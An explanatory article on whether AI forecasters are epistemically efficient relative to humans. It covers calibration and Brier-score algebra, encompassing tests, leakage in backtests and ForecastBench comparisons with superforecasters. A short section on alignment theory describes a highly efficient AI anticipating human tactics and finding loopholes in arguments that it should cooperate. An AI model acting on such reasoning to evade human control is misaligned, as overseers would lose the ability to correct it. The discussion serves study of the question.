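# Are AI forecasters epistemically efficient relative to humans? The evidence from forecasting tournaments and calibration

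## What does it mean for an AI to be epistemically efficient relative to humans?

An AI system is epistemically efficient relative to a group of people, within a given domain, if they cannot predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low. The estimates may still be badly wrong, but nobody in the group knows beforehand which way to correct them.

The definition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who set it out in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped to start. He was thinking of machines far more capable than people. Since then, language models, the programs behind chatbots, have begun to forecast elections, wars and economic statistics alongside human forecasters. It is now a practical question whether, after a model and a good human forecaster have each given a probability,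 the human still knows something that is not reflected in the model's probability.

Forecasts of real events are the best public evidence on whether AI is efficient relative to humans, because forecasters commit to their answers before anyone knows the outcome, and people and programs can answer the same questions. But a program could be as accurate as the best people on average and still make mistakes that those people could have pointed out beforehand. Efficiency is therefore a stricter standard than equal accuracy, because it requires that people be unable to identify such mistakes in advance.

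Yudkowsky's entry pairs epistemic efficiency with instrumental efficiency. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well, judged by the agent's own preferences, as the best one you can think of. A program that picks chess moves could be instrumentally efficient, and one that assigns probabilities to events could be epistemically efficient.

### Stars and share prices

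A superintelligence (a machine that outperforms every human at every cognitive task) may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but nobody should expect to know in advance that it will overestimate the number by 10%. If an astronomer had a good reason to expect that overestimate, the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and lower its estimate before answering, leaving only errors that the astronomer did not predict.

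Yudkowsky says the argument holds only if the machine can always learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that a human or a human institution uses. If people could consider some true ideas that the machine could not, they would sometimes make better predictions.

Yudkowsky's example is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that the prices of heavily traded assets already reflect the available information. On this view, anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% moves in the shares of S&P 500 companies over a month is mistaken. Share prices do turn out to be wrong, sometimes by a lot, and then correct sharply, but nobody can reliably predict those corrections. Yudkowsky adds that when somebody makes steady money from a simple strategy of selling options, we should suspect that the strategy will one day lose all of it. So a run of wins against the market price is weak evidence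 that the winner knows better, and so is beating a model on a few dozen questions.

A reader of the Arbital entry described playing a trading game in which every other player seemed efficient relative to the reader. Any single bet might make money, since the market might well be wrong, but the reader would lose in expectation by betting at all.

The market analogy illustrates efficiency well but is a weaker reason to expect it from a language model. A trader who spots a mispriced share can profit by buying or selling it, and the trading moves the price until the opportunity is gone. A person who spots a bias in a model's forecasts has no comparable way to correct it, and the model may keep making the same mistake for as long as it is in use. The case for a model's efficiency therefore has to rest on the argument about the star, which is that the model can do any reasoning its critics can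 do and will apply the result. That is plausible for a superintelligence, but somebody has to check whether it is true of existing systems.

### Relative to whom, and about what

Efficiency in one domain doesn't necessarily extend to another, even when the two are closely connected. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a large company, whose share price is efficient even though the company itself is not. The price often falls after the company does something stupid. Outsiders may know for years that a chief executive is a bad choice, and the shares may jump on the day the executive leaves, but the mistake persists because outsiders have no way to profit by correcting it. Yudkowsky allows a possible exception, in limited domains, for the very few firms that have run internal prediction markets (markets in which people bet on future events) with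 enough participants and subsidy.

Whether an AI is efficient depends just as much on which people it is compared with. If the question is whether a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting, a layperson who has seen the headlines probably has nothing to add to the forecast of a model that has processed the same headlines and several hundred other articles. A skilled generalist might notice that the model's forecast doesn't account for how rarely this bank surprises people. A specialist might know that two committee members have changed their minds, and traders in interest-rate contracts might already have priced that in. The model could be efficient relative to the layperson but not relative to the generalist, the specialist or the traders.

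Research on AI forecasting mostly compares models with a few established groups of forecasters. Superforecasters are people with a sustained top record in forecasting tournaments. The label comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to lead and which competed in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Pros are forecasters whom Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, selects and pays based on their track records. The two groups are selected separately, so a model that matches superforecasters does not necessarily match Pros. Members of both groups tend to be generalists. The comparison usually leaves out specialists, such as someone who has spent twenty years studying one country's politics, even though they are the people most likely to know where a model will go wrong on their subject.

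Market prices are another benchmark. If a contract pays one dollar when an event happens and trades at 70 cents, traders collectively give the event a probability of roughly 70%.

Most of the machine competitors are bots, automated forecasters that give one or more language models search tools and a fixed procedure. The surrounding program, or scaffold, runs the searches, splits up the question and combines several forecasts into one. The same model can do better or worse with a different scaffold, so a bot's record reflects both.

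### Calibration, the Brier score and the formal statement

A forecast here is a probability that some event will happen by a stated date. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A single forecast of 70% can't simply be called right or wrong, so researchers judge many forecasts together, mainly using two measures.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

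Suppose a model gives 70% on each of 100 questions, and 70 of the events happen. The model is perfectly calibrated. Each event that happens contributes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each one that doesn't contributes 0.7² = 0.49, so the Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Now suppose that a human sorts the questions into two piles of 50 before any of the outcomes are known, and that 45 of the events happen in one pile and 25 in the other. By answering 90% for the likelier pile and 50% for the other, the human gets a better score of 0.17. The model is inefficient relative to this human despite its perfect calibration, because the human could tell in advance which of its forecasts were too low and which were too high.

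The formal statement of efficiency captures the difference:

$$E[Y \mid p, h] = p$$

Here p is the AI's forecast, h is the information the human has (including their own judgement), and the left-hand side is the average outcome over cases with that p and that h. If the AI is efficient and we group the questions on which it gave 70% by anything the human knew at the time, about 70% of the events happen in every group. In the example the averages were 90% and 50%, so the equation fails. Researchers can test the equation by regressing outcomes on both the AI's and the human's forecasts.

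Averaging both sides over h gives E[Y | p] = p, which is calibration. An efficient AI is therefore calibrated, but the example shows that a calibrated AI may be far from efficient.

It also follows that an efficient AI punishes every attempt to improve on it, at least on average. Let q be any forecast that the human makes from p and h. Then

$$E[(q-Y)^2] = E[(p-Y)^2] + E[(q-p)^2]$$

To see why, write q − Y as (q − p) + (p − Y) and square it. The cross term is 2(q − p)(p − Y). Fixing p and h also fixes q, and by the definition of efficiency p − Y then averages zero, so the cross term vanishes on average. The human's Brier score is therefore the AI's Brier score plus the mean squared distance between their forecasts. If the two piles in the example had been alike, with 35 events happening in each, the human's answers of 90% and 50% would have scored 0.25, which is worse than the model's 0.21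 by exactly 0.2². The same algebra applies to the player in the trading game.

The equation also shows that an AI can be efficient without knowing much. An AI that gives 50% on every toss of a fair coin is efficient relative to everybody, even though it predicts the tosses no better than chance. Efficiency relative to people is easy to achieve on questions where they know almost nothing, and harder when h contains a lot of information.

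The standard differs from group to group because h does. If one person knows everything that another knows, then an AI that is efficient relative to the better-informed person is also efficient relative to the other. But one group rarely knows everything that another does. Superforecasters may have a better sense of how often a given kind of event happens, while specialists may know more about the particular case, so showing that an AI is efficient relative to one group would not show that it is efficient relative to the other.

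It is not obvious what to put into h. The usual version of the efficient-market hypothesis covers only public information, so an insider who knows of a coming merger can still beat the price. Forecasting has insiders too, and even someone who has just read this morning's paper may be able to correct a bot whose search results stop at last week. Taken strictly, the definition counts that as inefficiency, but it is a different failing from poor reasoning, and better search might fix it without any change to the model.

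### Why alignment theorists use the idea

Researchers on AI alignment, who try to make powerful AI systems pursue what people intend, often meet arguments of the form "the AI will wrongly believe X". In a film, a robot may lose because it cannot understand why a human would die for a friend. A more serious proposal might count on a powerful system to cooperate because it will overestimate people's ability to punish it. Whoever makes this proposal claims to know in advance which way the system will err. If the system is epistemically efficient relative to that person on that subject, it does not make errors that the person can foresee in this way, so the proposal needs some other support.

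Yudkowsky suggests being at least as sceptical of such claims as a believer in efficient markets would be of an uncle who boasts that he foresaw a rise in General Motors shares. In Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, he writes that an AI both epistemically and instrumentally efficient relative to human civilisation could use any tactic that a human can think of, anticipate any that a human has thought of, and find any loophole visible to humans in an argument that it ought to cooperate. He calls efficiency sufficient but not necessary for these abilities.

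None of this establishes that a given AI is efficient. A commenter on the Arbital entry tried to prove that superintelligences are, from two assumptions. The first is that an AI would correct any bias it knew of. The second is that a superintelligence by definition beats humans at every task, including predicting the remaining error in its own forecasts. So if humans could predict that error, the superintelligence could too, and would already have removed it.

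The proof needs more support for its step from "better than humans" to "able to see everything that humans see". A forecaster can be better at a task on average and still miss particular things that a weaker forecaster catches. If "better" means at least as good in every case, the proof is valid, but its premise already includes most of its conclusion.

### Does the threshold matter?

Another commenter on the same entry doubted that the concept is very useful, having seen very few arguments about superintelligence that rely on it. The commenter took being efficient relative to someone to mean, roughly, being smarter than that person in every way, whereas the systems people usually discuss are smarter only in some ways. The commenter argued that neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind when AI becomes smarter in every way. Efficiency would be sufficient for many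 interesting phenomena but necessary for almost none. The commenter even thought that assuming an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier. According to a related comment under *Advanced agent properties*, Yudkowsky himself often describes the problems as hard precisely for agents that are not yet efficient, especially at predicting human behaviour.

Yudkowsky concedes in reply that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". He defends it as a property to expect from enough raw cognitive power, with precedents in market prices and game-playing programs, and as a short answer to people who predict that a very capable machine will make a foolish mistake. It also distinguishes superintelligences from corporations, which some people would like to treat as equally worrying. He adds that an AI that is efficient in no domain is not relevant,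 since it could not even play superhuman chess. That seems too strong, at least if he means efficiency relative to all of humanity, because according to the entry itself, the chess programs of its day were not yet efficient in that sense, although they were much better than any human player.

The commenter seems right that efficiency is generally not a fundamental threshold, and the algebra supports this. The most that people can lower an AI's Brier score by using what they know is the mean squared gap between p and E[Y | p, h], which can shrink smoothly to zero as the AI improves. But the commenter concedes that efficiency is a fundamental threshold on one measure, how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. This may be a side issue in arguments about catastrophe, but it is the main issue for anyone deciding whether to keep paying human forecasters once a model has given its forecast.

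## What kind of result would show efficiency, and what would not?

It is easier to show that an AI is inefficient than to show that it is efficient. If a human reliably gets a better Brier score than the AI on the same questions, the AI is not efficient relative to that human, because nobody can expect to outscore an AI that is efficient relative to them.

The win has to be reliable because the worse forecaster often comes out ahead by luck. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation comparing a perfect forecaster with one whose probabilities contain added noise. In a 50-question tournament, the noisy forecaster wins 24% of the time.

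A tie does not establish efficiency, though, and neither does a win for the AI.

### Why a tie counts against efficiency

Suppose an AI and a human forecast a long list of events, each with a prior probability of 50%. For each event they get different signals, perhaps the AI from reading all the news coverage and the human from talking to somebody in the ministry. Each signal is right 80% of the time, and whatever the outcome, whether one is right has no bearing on whether the other is. Each forecaster answers 80% when their signal points to yes and 20% when it points to no. Both are calibrated, and both have a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

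| AI's forecast | Human's forecast | Share of questions | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 34% | 94% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 16% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 34% | 6% |

When the AI forecasts 80% and the human forecasts 20%, the two signals cancel out and the true chance is 50%, so a human who sees the AI's forecast knows that it is 30 points too high. When both forecast 80%, both are too low. The true chance is 94%, because two yes signals are sixteen times as likely if the event is going to happen (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) as if it isn't (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). Somebody who pooled the signals and forecast the percentages in the last column would score about 0.118.

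The tie is evidence that the AI is inefficient. An efficient AI beats a human by the mean squared distance between their forecasts, so the two can tie only if they give the same probability on every question. Here they are 60 percentage points apart on 32% of the questions, so an efficient AI would have won by about 0.115. When two forecasters tie, the average of their forecasts also beats both of them by a quarter of the mean squared distance, and here it scores 0.131. So if a model ties with a group of skilled people while often disagreeing with them, and the tie isn't due to chance, those people know something that the model's forecasts leave out.

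If the AI's signal is instead 90% reliable and the human's is unchanged, the AI says 90% or 10%, and its Brier score of 0.09 beats the human's 0.16. But when the AI says 90% and the human says 20%, the true chance is about 69%. (That pair of signals has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 if the event is going to happen and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 if it isn't, and 0.18/0.26 is 69%.) The human, though a much weaker forecaster, can still tell that the AI is about 21 points too high, and pooling the two forecasts still lowers the AI's score from 0.09 to about 0.075.

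Real forecasters read many of the same sources, so they gain less from pooling their forecasts than they would if their information were independent. In the extreme case, where the AI has all of the human's information as well as its own, the human's forecast adds nothing.

### The combination test

Nobody can observe the signals behind real forecasts, but researchers can run a combination test, which checks whether adding human forecasts to the AI's improves accuracy. The usual tool is a regression on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 1.39 at 80% and about −1.39 at 20%. If r is the human's forecast, the regression is

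$$L(P(Y=1)) = a + b\,L(p) + c\,L(r)$$

If the AI is efficient relative to the human, the intercept a should be 0, the weight b on the AI's forecast should be 1, and the weight c on the human's forecast should be 0. The best estimate is then the AI's forecast, whatever the human says.

In the two-signal example, a is 0 and both weights are 1, because with a 50% prior the log-odds of independent signals add. Forecasts of 80% and 20% give combined log-odds of 1.39 − 1.39 = 0, or 50%. If the AI's signal becomes 90% reliable, the human's weight is still 1, and the combined log-odds are 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, or 69%. So c measures how much the human's forecast adds to the AI's, not how good a forecaster the human is.

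The other two coefficients, a and b, also matter. If c is 0 but b is 0.8, the AI's probabilities are too extreme, and anyone who knows this can correct them without knowing anything about the events. If a is negative and b is 1, the AI overestimates how often events happen. A fixed recalibration rule might correct either error, but until someone applies it, the AI is not efficient relative to people who know about the error.

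Economists have used tests of this kind, called forecast encompassing tests, for decades. One forecast encompasses another if it already contains all the useful information in the other. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, presents encompassing as an alternative to comparing accuracy. *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall* (2019) describes the standard procedure, which is to regress outcomes on both forecasts and test whether the first has a weight of one and the second a weight of zero. Clements and Harvey (2010) developed versions for probabilities in *Forecast encompassing tests and probability forecasts*. More recently, *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) regressed whether the United States was in recession on the log-odds of a new model's forecasts and those of a benchmark, using a probit regression instead of a logistic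 one. A zero weight on the benchmark means that it adds no useful information to the new model's forecast.

A zero weight on the human forecast would be the best single piece of evidence for efficiency, but it could mislead. With few questions, the estimate is imprecise, and a weight of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.3 is compatible both with efficiency and with a human who could improve the forecast considerably. The regression also assumes one way of combining forecasts, and *Combining probability forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2011) shows that whether one forecast encompasses another can depend on that choice. It also makes sense to repeat the test by topic, because people might improve the AI's forecasts of wars and worsen its forecasts of share prices, with an average effect near zero.

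The more basic limitation is that r is a single number and can't capture everything people know. Someone with no view of their own on a question might still have noticed that a certain bot overreacts to alarming headlines. A stricter test is to show people the AI's forecasts, let them change any they like, and score the results. If the AI is efficient, the changes will make the Brier score worse on average.

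All this requires people and the AI to forecast the same questions at the same time, and not every comparison does this. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters. But Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, a company built around superforecasters, complains in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* (August 2026) that the benchmark's superforecaster forecasts are two years old and that today's models answer completely different questions. Researchers can adjust average scores for differences in question difficulty, but a combination test needs both a human and an AI forecast for each question.

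### The trouble with backtests

A live test can take months or years to produce results. Many researchers therefore run backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened, supposedly without access to the answers. The main danger is leakage, when information about the outcome reaches the model through its training data or its searches. Leakage is especially damaging to a test of efficiency, because human forecasts can't improve the forecast of a model that has seen the answer. The weight on the human forecast then falls towards zero, and the model looks efficient.

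The best-known case is FiveThirtyNine, a bot that the Center for AI Safety announced in September 2024. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a fairly simple scaffold around GPT-4o. The bot searches for news articles, summarises them, lists and weighs reasons for and against the event, and then gives a probability. The team tested it on 177 past Metaculus questions. They assumed GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and limited the searches to articles published before a set date. The bot's accuracy was 87.7%, and the Metaculus crowd's was 87.0%. The team reasoned that crowds of forecasters are mostly superhuman, so a bot that matches them is superhuman too.

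The Brier scores in the technical report were just as close, at 0.0934 for the bot and 0.0952 for the crowd. But the bot's score was recalibrated, and its raw score of 0.0999 was worse than the crowd's. Recalibration is a legitimate part of a forecasting system, and *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) also uses it. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, from the same month as the announcement, objected that nobody had recalibrated the crowd's forecasts too. FutureSearch is plainly right on this point, though it sells AI forecasting and declared a conflict of interest.

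Danny Halawi, who had led the work on an earlier forecasting system, found a worse problem. According to the discussion thread *AI forecasting bots incoming*, he ran the 539 code on 324 new questions, all opened after November 2023, and got a Brier score of 0.195, against 0.141 for the crowd. One commenter pointed out that this gap was about as large as the one between the bot and somebody who answers 50% to every question. Halawi also found that GPT-4o could name Mike Johnson as speaker of the US House. Johnson became speaker at the end of October 2023, and this was the subject of a Metaculus question in the dataset. At least one commenter wanted somebody else to check the replication before trusting it.

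Another participant in *AI forecasting bots incoming* searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", one of the team's own examples, with a cutoff of 1 October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 2024. He later found that the 539 code checked for tags showing when an article was last updated, so this article may not have reached the bot, though he doubted the tags were reliable.

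A reader of the thread also asked the bot for the probability that Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030, before 2040 and before 2050, and got 35%, 30% and 30%. These can't all be right, since anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040. Someone who knew nothing about Iran could have replaced each of the first two answers with 32.5% and been certain of a better combined Brier score. So even if the comparison with the crowd had held up, the bot would not have been efficient relative to an attentive reader.

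*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) is the main published work on these problems. Some leakage occurs even without search. In 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 was a reasonable question. A model given that question in a 2025 backtest can work out that the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers because they had already resolved. Questions that a model writes from old news articles are even worse, since the news mostly reports things that happened. On one such dataset, a small 2021 language model that was given no articles chose the correct answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

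Accurate dates do not fully solve the search problem either, because today's search engine still ranks the old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. They concede that they have no proof such flaws inflated any particular result.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google to research 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the date filter set to the day each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that day, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. One result for a question about North Korean missile launches was a database first published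 in 2017 and updated until 2023. Another was a 2016 article whose sidebar linked to news of a launch in December 2023.

They then had a model forecast 93 of the questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. It scored 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that leaked major information or the answer itself. The same model judged which pages were leaky, so its misreadings might affect both steps, though its judgements mostly agreed with human annotators'. 539's lead over the crowd was 0.0018, so leakage with this large an effect on three of its 177 questions would account for the whole lead.

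Telling a model to forget what it knows does not work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 questions, some resolved before the models' training data ended and some after. The models did much better on the older questions, and an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed just 48% of the gap. Because the later questions might have been harder, the paper also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, scored 0.136, better than the 0.204 scored by GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September. On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. Reading the models' written reasoning does not reveal the problem, because almost none of it mentioned later events. The models trained specifically for reasoning had the cleanest write-ups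 and the largest remaining gaps.

Developers have responded with stronger precautions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a backtest that filters searches by date, uses a language model to screen the results for leaks, sets a cutoff date on every data tool, and blocks the websites that settle the questions. These precautions should remove most of the obvious leaks, but they don't change how the search engine ranks results. Paleka and colleagues also note that screening can distort a test. An article that was later updated may originally have pointed to the wrong answer, and removing it means the model never sees a misleading source that a forecaster at the time would have read.

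Using live questions avoids leakage, but a bot can still copy the crowd. If it finds the crowd's current forecast and repeats it, it will match the crowd, and a combination test may well give the crowd a weight of zero. That result is genuine in a narrow sense, since the crowd has nothing to add to its own forecast, but it doesn't show how the bot would do on questions without a crowd forecast to copy. Paleka and colleagues propose giving models the crowd's forecast openly and measuring how much they improve on it.

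### Crowds and winners

Comparing one bot with the median of many people puts the bot at a disadvantage, because people make different mistakes and combining their forecasts cancels some of them out. On every question, the Brier score of the average forecast is lower than the average of the individual scores by exactly the variance of the forecasts. If three people say 50%, 70% and 90% and the event happens, their scores average 0.117, but the average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. Medians usually have a similar benefit. A bot can therefore lose to the crowd median and still forecast better than nearly everyone in the crowd.

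*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) notes that the crowd is generally stronger than individual forecasters. The paper's system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd (lower is better). The system was therefore inefficient relative to the crowd as a whole, but most individual members' forecasts might have done little to improve its own.

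The reverse mistake is to combine many models and compare the result with one person, or with a group too small to show a difference. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, a 2024 paper by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, took the median of twelve models' forecasts on 31 questions and reported that its accuracy was not statistically different from a human crowd's. As FutureSearch points out, the paper counted two groups as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. The humans scored about 0.19, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so the same standard would count those two as equivalent.

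It is also misleading to pick the best of many bots after the results are in. Suppose that a hundred bots are all exactly as good as one human, and that luck moves each bot's score up or down by about 0.02, independently of the others. On average, the top bot will look 0.05 better than the human, and it will probably lose that lead in the next tournament. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether any of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market prices they were shown, and found that none had after allowing for the number of tests.

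The problem gets worse when forecasters guess boldly about a cause that many questions share. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden coin flip that gives every event in a long list either a two-thirds or a one-third chance of happening, much as one election can affect hundreds of questions about the following year. A forecaster who doesn't know how the coin landed should give every event a 50% chance. Suppose one gambler instead gives every event 67% and another gives every event 33%. On a logarithmic score, where higher is better, the forecaster who says 50% averages −0.69 per question, the gambler who guessed right −0.64 and the one who guessed wrong −0.87. Gambling gives a worse score on average, but on a long list one of the two gamblers nearly always has the best score.

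For the same reason, a human win is limited evidence that an AI is inefficient. The honest forecaster is efficient relative to everyone who hasn't seen the coin, yet comes second every time. With enough human contestants, some will beat an efficient AI on any set of questions that depend on the same few events, however many questions there are. Human wins refute efficiency only if the same person or group, chosen beforehand, keeps winning over several separate periods.

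## How do models compare with superforecasters on ForecastBench?

ForecastBench is the main public comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up. But the 39 superforecasters made all their forecasts in July 2024, and the leading AI systems have answered entirely different questions since then. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December, so any comparison with superforecasters on ForecastBench still depends on the 2024 forecasts.

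### The questions

Every two weeks, the institute gives AI developers 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so leakage is not a concern. It draws the questions ten days before the forecasts are due but releases them only on the due date, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. A system joins the main leaderboard 50 days later, when enough of its questions have resolved to give a fairly stable score.

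Half of the questions are market questions, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In September 2025 they included whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030 and whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of the month. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated data on armed conflict, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia pages. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its average for the previous year. Forecasters give one probability for each market question but several for each dataset question, for dates between a week and ten years away.

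The institute averages the scores in each half separately, and the overall score is the mean of the two averages. Market questions tend to resolve slowly, so the few that have resolved get a lot of weight. According to Dominus, only 57 of the market questions answered by the superforecasters had resolved by August 2026, compared with 521 dataset questions, so each resolved market question counted about nine times as much as a dataset question.

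### The 2024 round

Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters to forecast 200 questions for *ForecastBench*. Each superforecaster had nine days to answer a random set of 20 questions and could answer more. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and reasoning and discuss each question. Each question received at least three superforecasts, and eight on average, and the researchers scored the median.

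The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.096. The public's median forecast scored 0.121, and the best of 17 language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. The superforecasters' lead over each was statistically significant (p < 0.001). They beat Claude on dataset questions (0.118 against 0.138) and by more on market questions (0.074 against 0.107), even though Claude received a recent market price with each market question. Without the prices, Claude's overall score was 0.136. Giving the models news articles didn't help.

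Some of the market questions were still open when Karger and colleagues calculated these scores, so they scored forecasts on those questions against the crowd's latest forecast instead of the outcome. All the questions came from one round, so the p-values can't rule out luck that affected the whole period. Still, the gap was large and is good evidence that the models of 2024 were not efficient relative to superforecasters.

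### Comparing people and models that answered different questions

The 2024 questions aren't a fair test of today's systems, because many of the answers are now public. But raw Brier scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable, since one set may be much easier. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an October 2025 post by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, introduced an adjustment for question difficulty.

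For dataset questions, the adjustment treats the score of forecaster i on question j as a sum:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = a_i + g_j + e_{ij}$$

Here a is lower for better forecasters, g is higher for harder questions, and e is noise. Estimating all the terms together lets us compare two forecasters who have no questions in common, through others who answered some of the same questions as each. For example, if the superforecasters beat an old model by 0.03 on questions from 2024, and a new model beats the old one by 0.02 on questions from 2026, the adjustment puts the superforecasters 0.01 ahead of the new model.

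This works only if the old model is equally good in both years. Its knowledge goes out of date, so it may do worse in 2026 than in 2024, which would make the new model look better than it is. The institute limits the problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. But comparing 2024 with 2026 then requires linking the years through several models, and each link adds some error.

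For market questions, the institute adjusts each forecaster's Brier score by subtracting the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. A negative adjusted score therefore means that the forecaster was more accurate than the market price. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market prices scored 0.1003, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173.

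That comparison is fair if market prices were as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026, but they may not have been. If traders now consult AI forecasts, for example, prices may have become more accurate, and the adjustment would make recent AI systems look worse than they are. A shift towards thinly traded questions would make them look better than they are. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters happened to get a mix of close and lopsided questions that made the market easier to beat. Correcting for the mix changed their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour.

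The institute also tested its method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. The rank correlation between adjusted scores and true skill was 0.91, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. The adjustment clearly improves on raw scores, but a simulation can't show whether old models or market prices stayed equally hard to beat.

### From 2024 to the spring of 2026

Superforecasters kept their lead for the next year and a half, but it shrank. The 2024 scores in the table are raw Brier scores on shared questions, and the later ones are adjusted for difficulty.

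| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 round | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) | 0.020 |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 (systems from Cassi AI and xAI) | 0.017 |

By October 2025, the public's median forecast had dropped from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd. GPT-4.5's position was less impressive than it looked because, on market questions, it mostly repeated the price in its prompt. Its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Bastani and colleagues reported this themselves and acknowledged that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions.

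The institute then let outside developers enter systems with any tools they liked. By January 2026, two of these were tied for second place, and Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe both in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. xAI's very simple system gave a preview version of Grok 4.20 the question, web search, search of posts on X and a tool for running code, then averaged eight forecasts. Cassi, a forecasting company, built a longer procedure that breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. If the resulting forecast differs a lot from the market price, a model can revise it. That last step improved Cassi's score by almost 0.01, more than half of its remaining distance from the superforecasters, so a good part of Cassi's accuracy came from human forecasts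 through the market price. The superforecasters had seen prices too, and some mentioned them in their written reasoning.

The institute regularly extrapolated the trend to estimate when AI would catch up with superforecasters. In October 2025 its central estimate was November 2026. By March 2026 it had moved to May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028. The superforecasters in a survey it published in February were mostly more cautious, with a median answer of 2028 for when AI would beat the benchmark.

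### The July 2026 announcement

The announcement came ten months before the latest central estimate. Cassi's newest system had the best overall score of any AI. The institute could not statistically distinguish it, or submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind, from the superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system and an anonymous entry ranked above the superforecaster median, which no AI system had done before. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

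The institute also keeps a preliminary leaderboard, which ranks new entries on dataset questions only. Seventeen submissions on it ranked above the superforecasters. Until very recently, only one submission, from Google DeepMind, had done so. The top three came from Torchcast, whose system uses several AI agents to gather evidence and produce competing views of each question.

The claim of parity rests on one-sided significance tests. Their p-values appear to measure how often chance alone would give superforecasters at least as large a lead if the AI were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, so chance could easily explain its deficit. It was 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. These values are too high to rule out equality by the usual 5% standard, but they are still weak evidence that the superforecasters are better.

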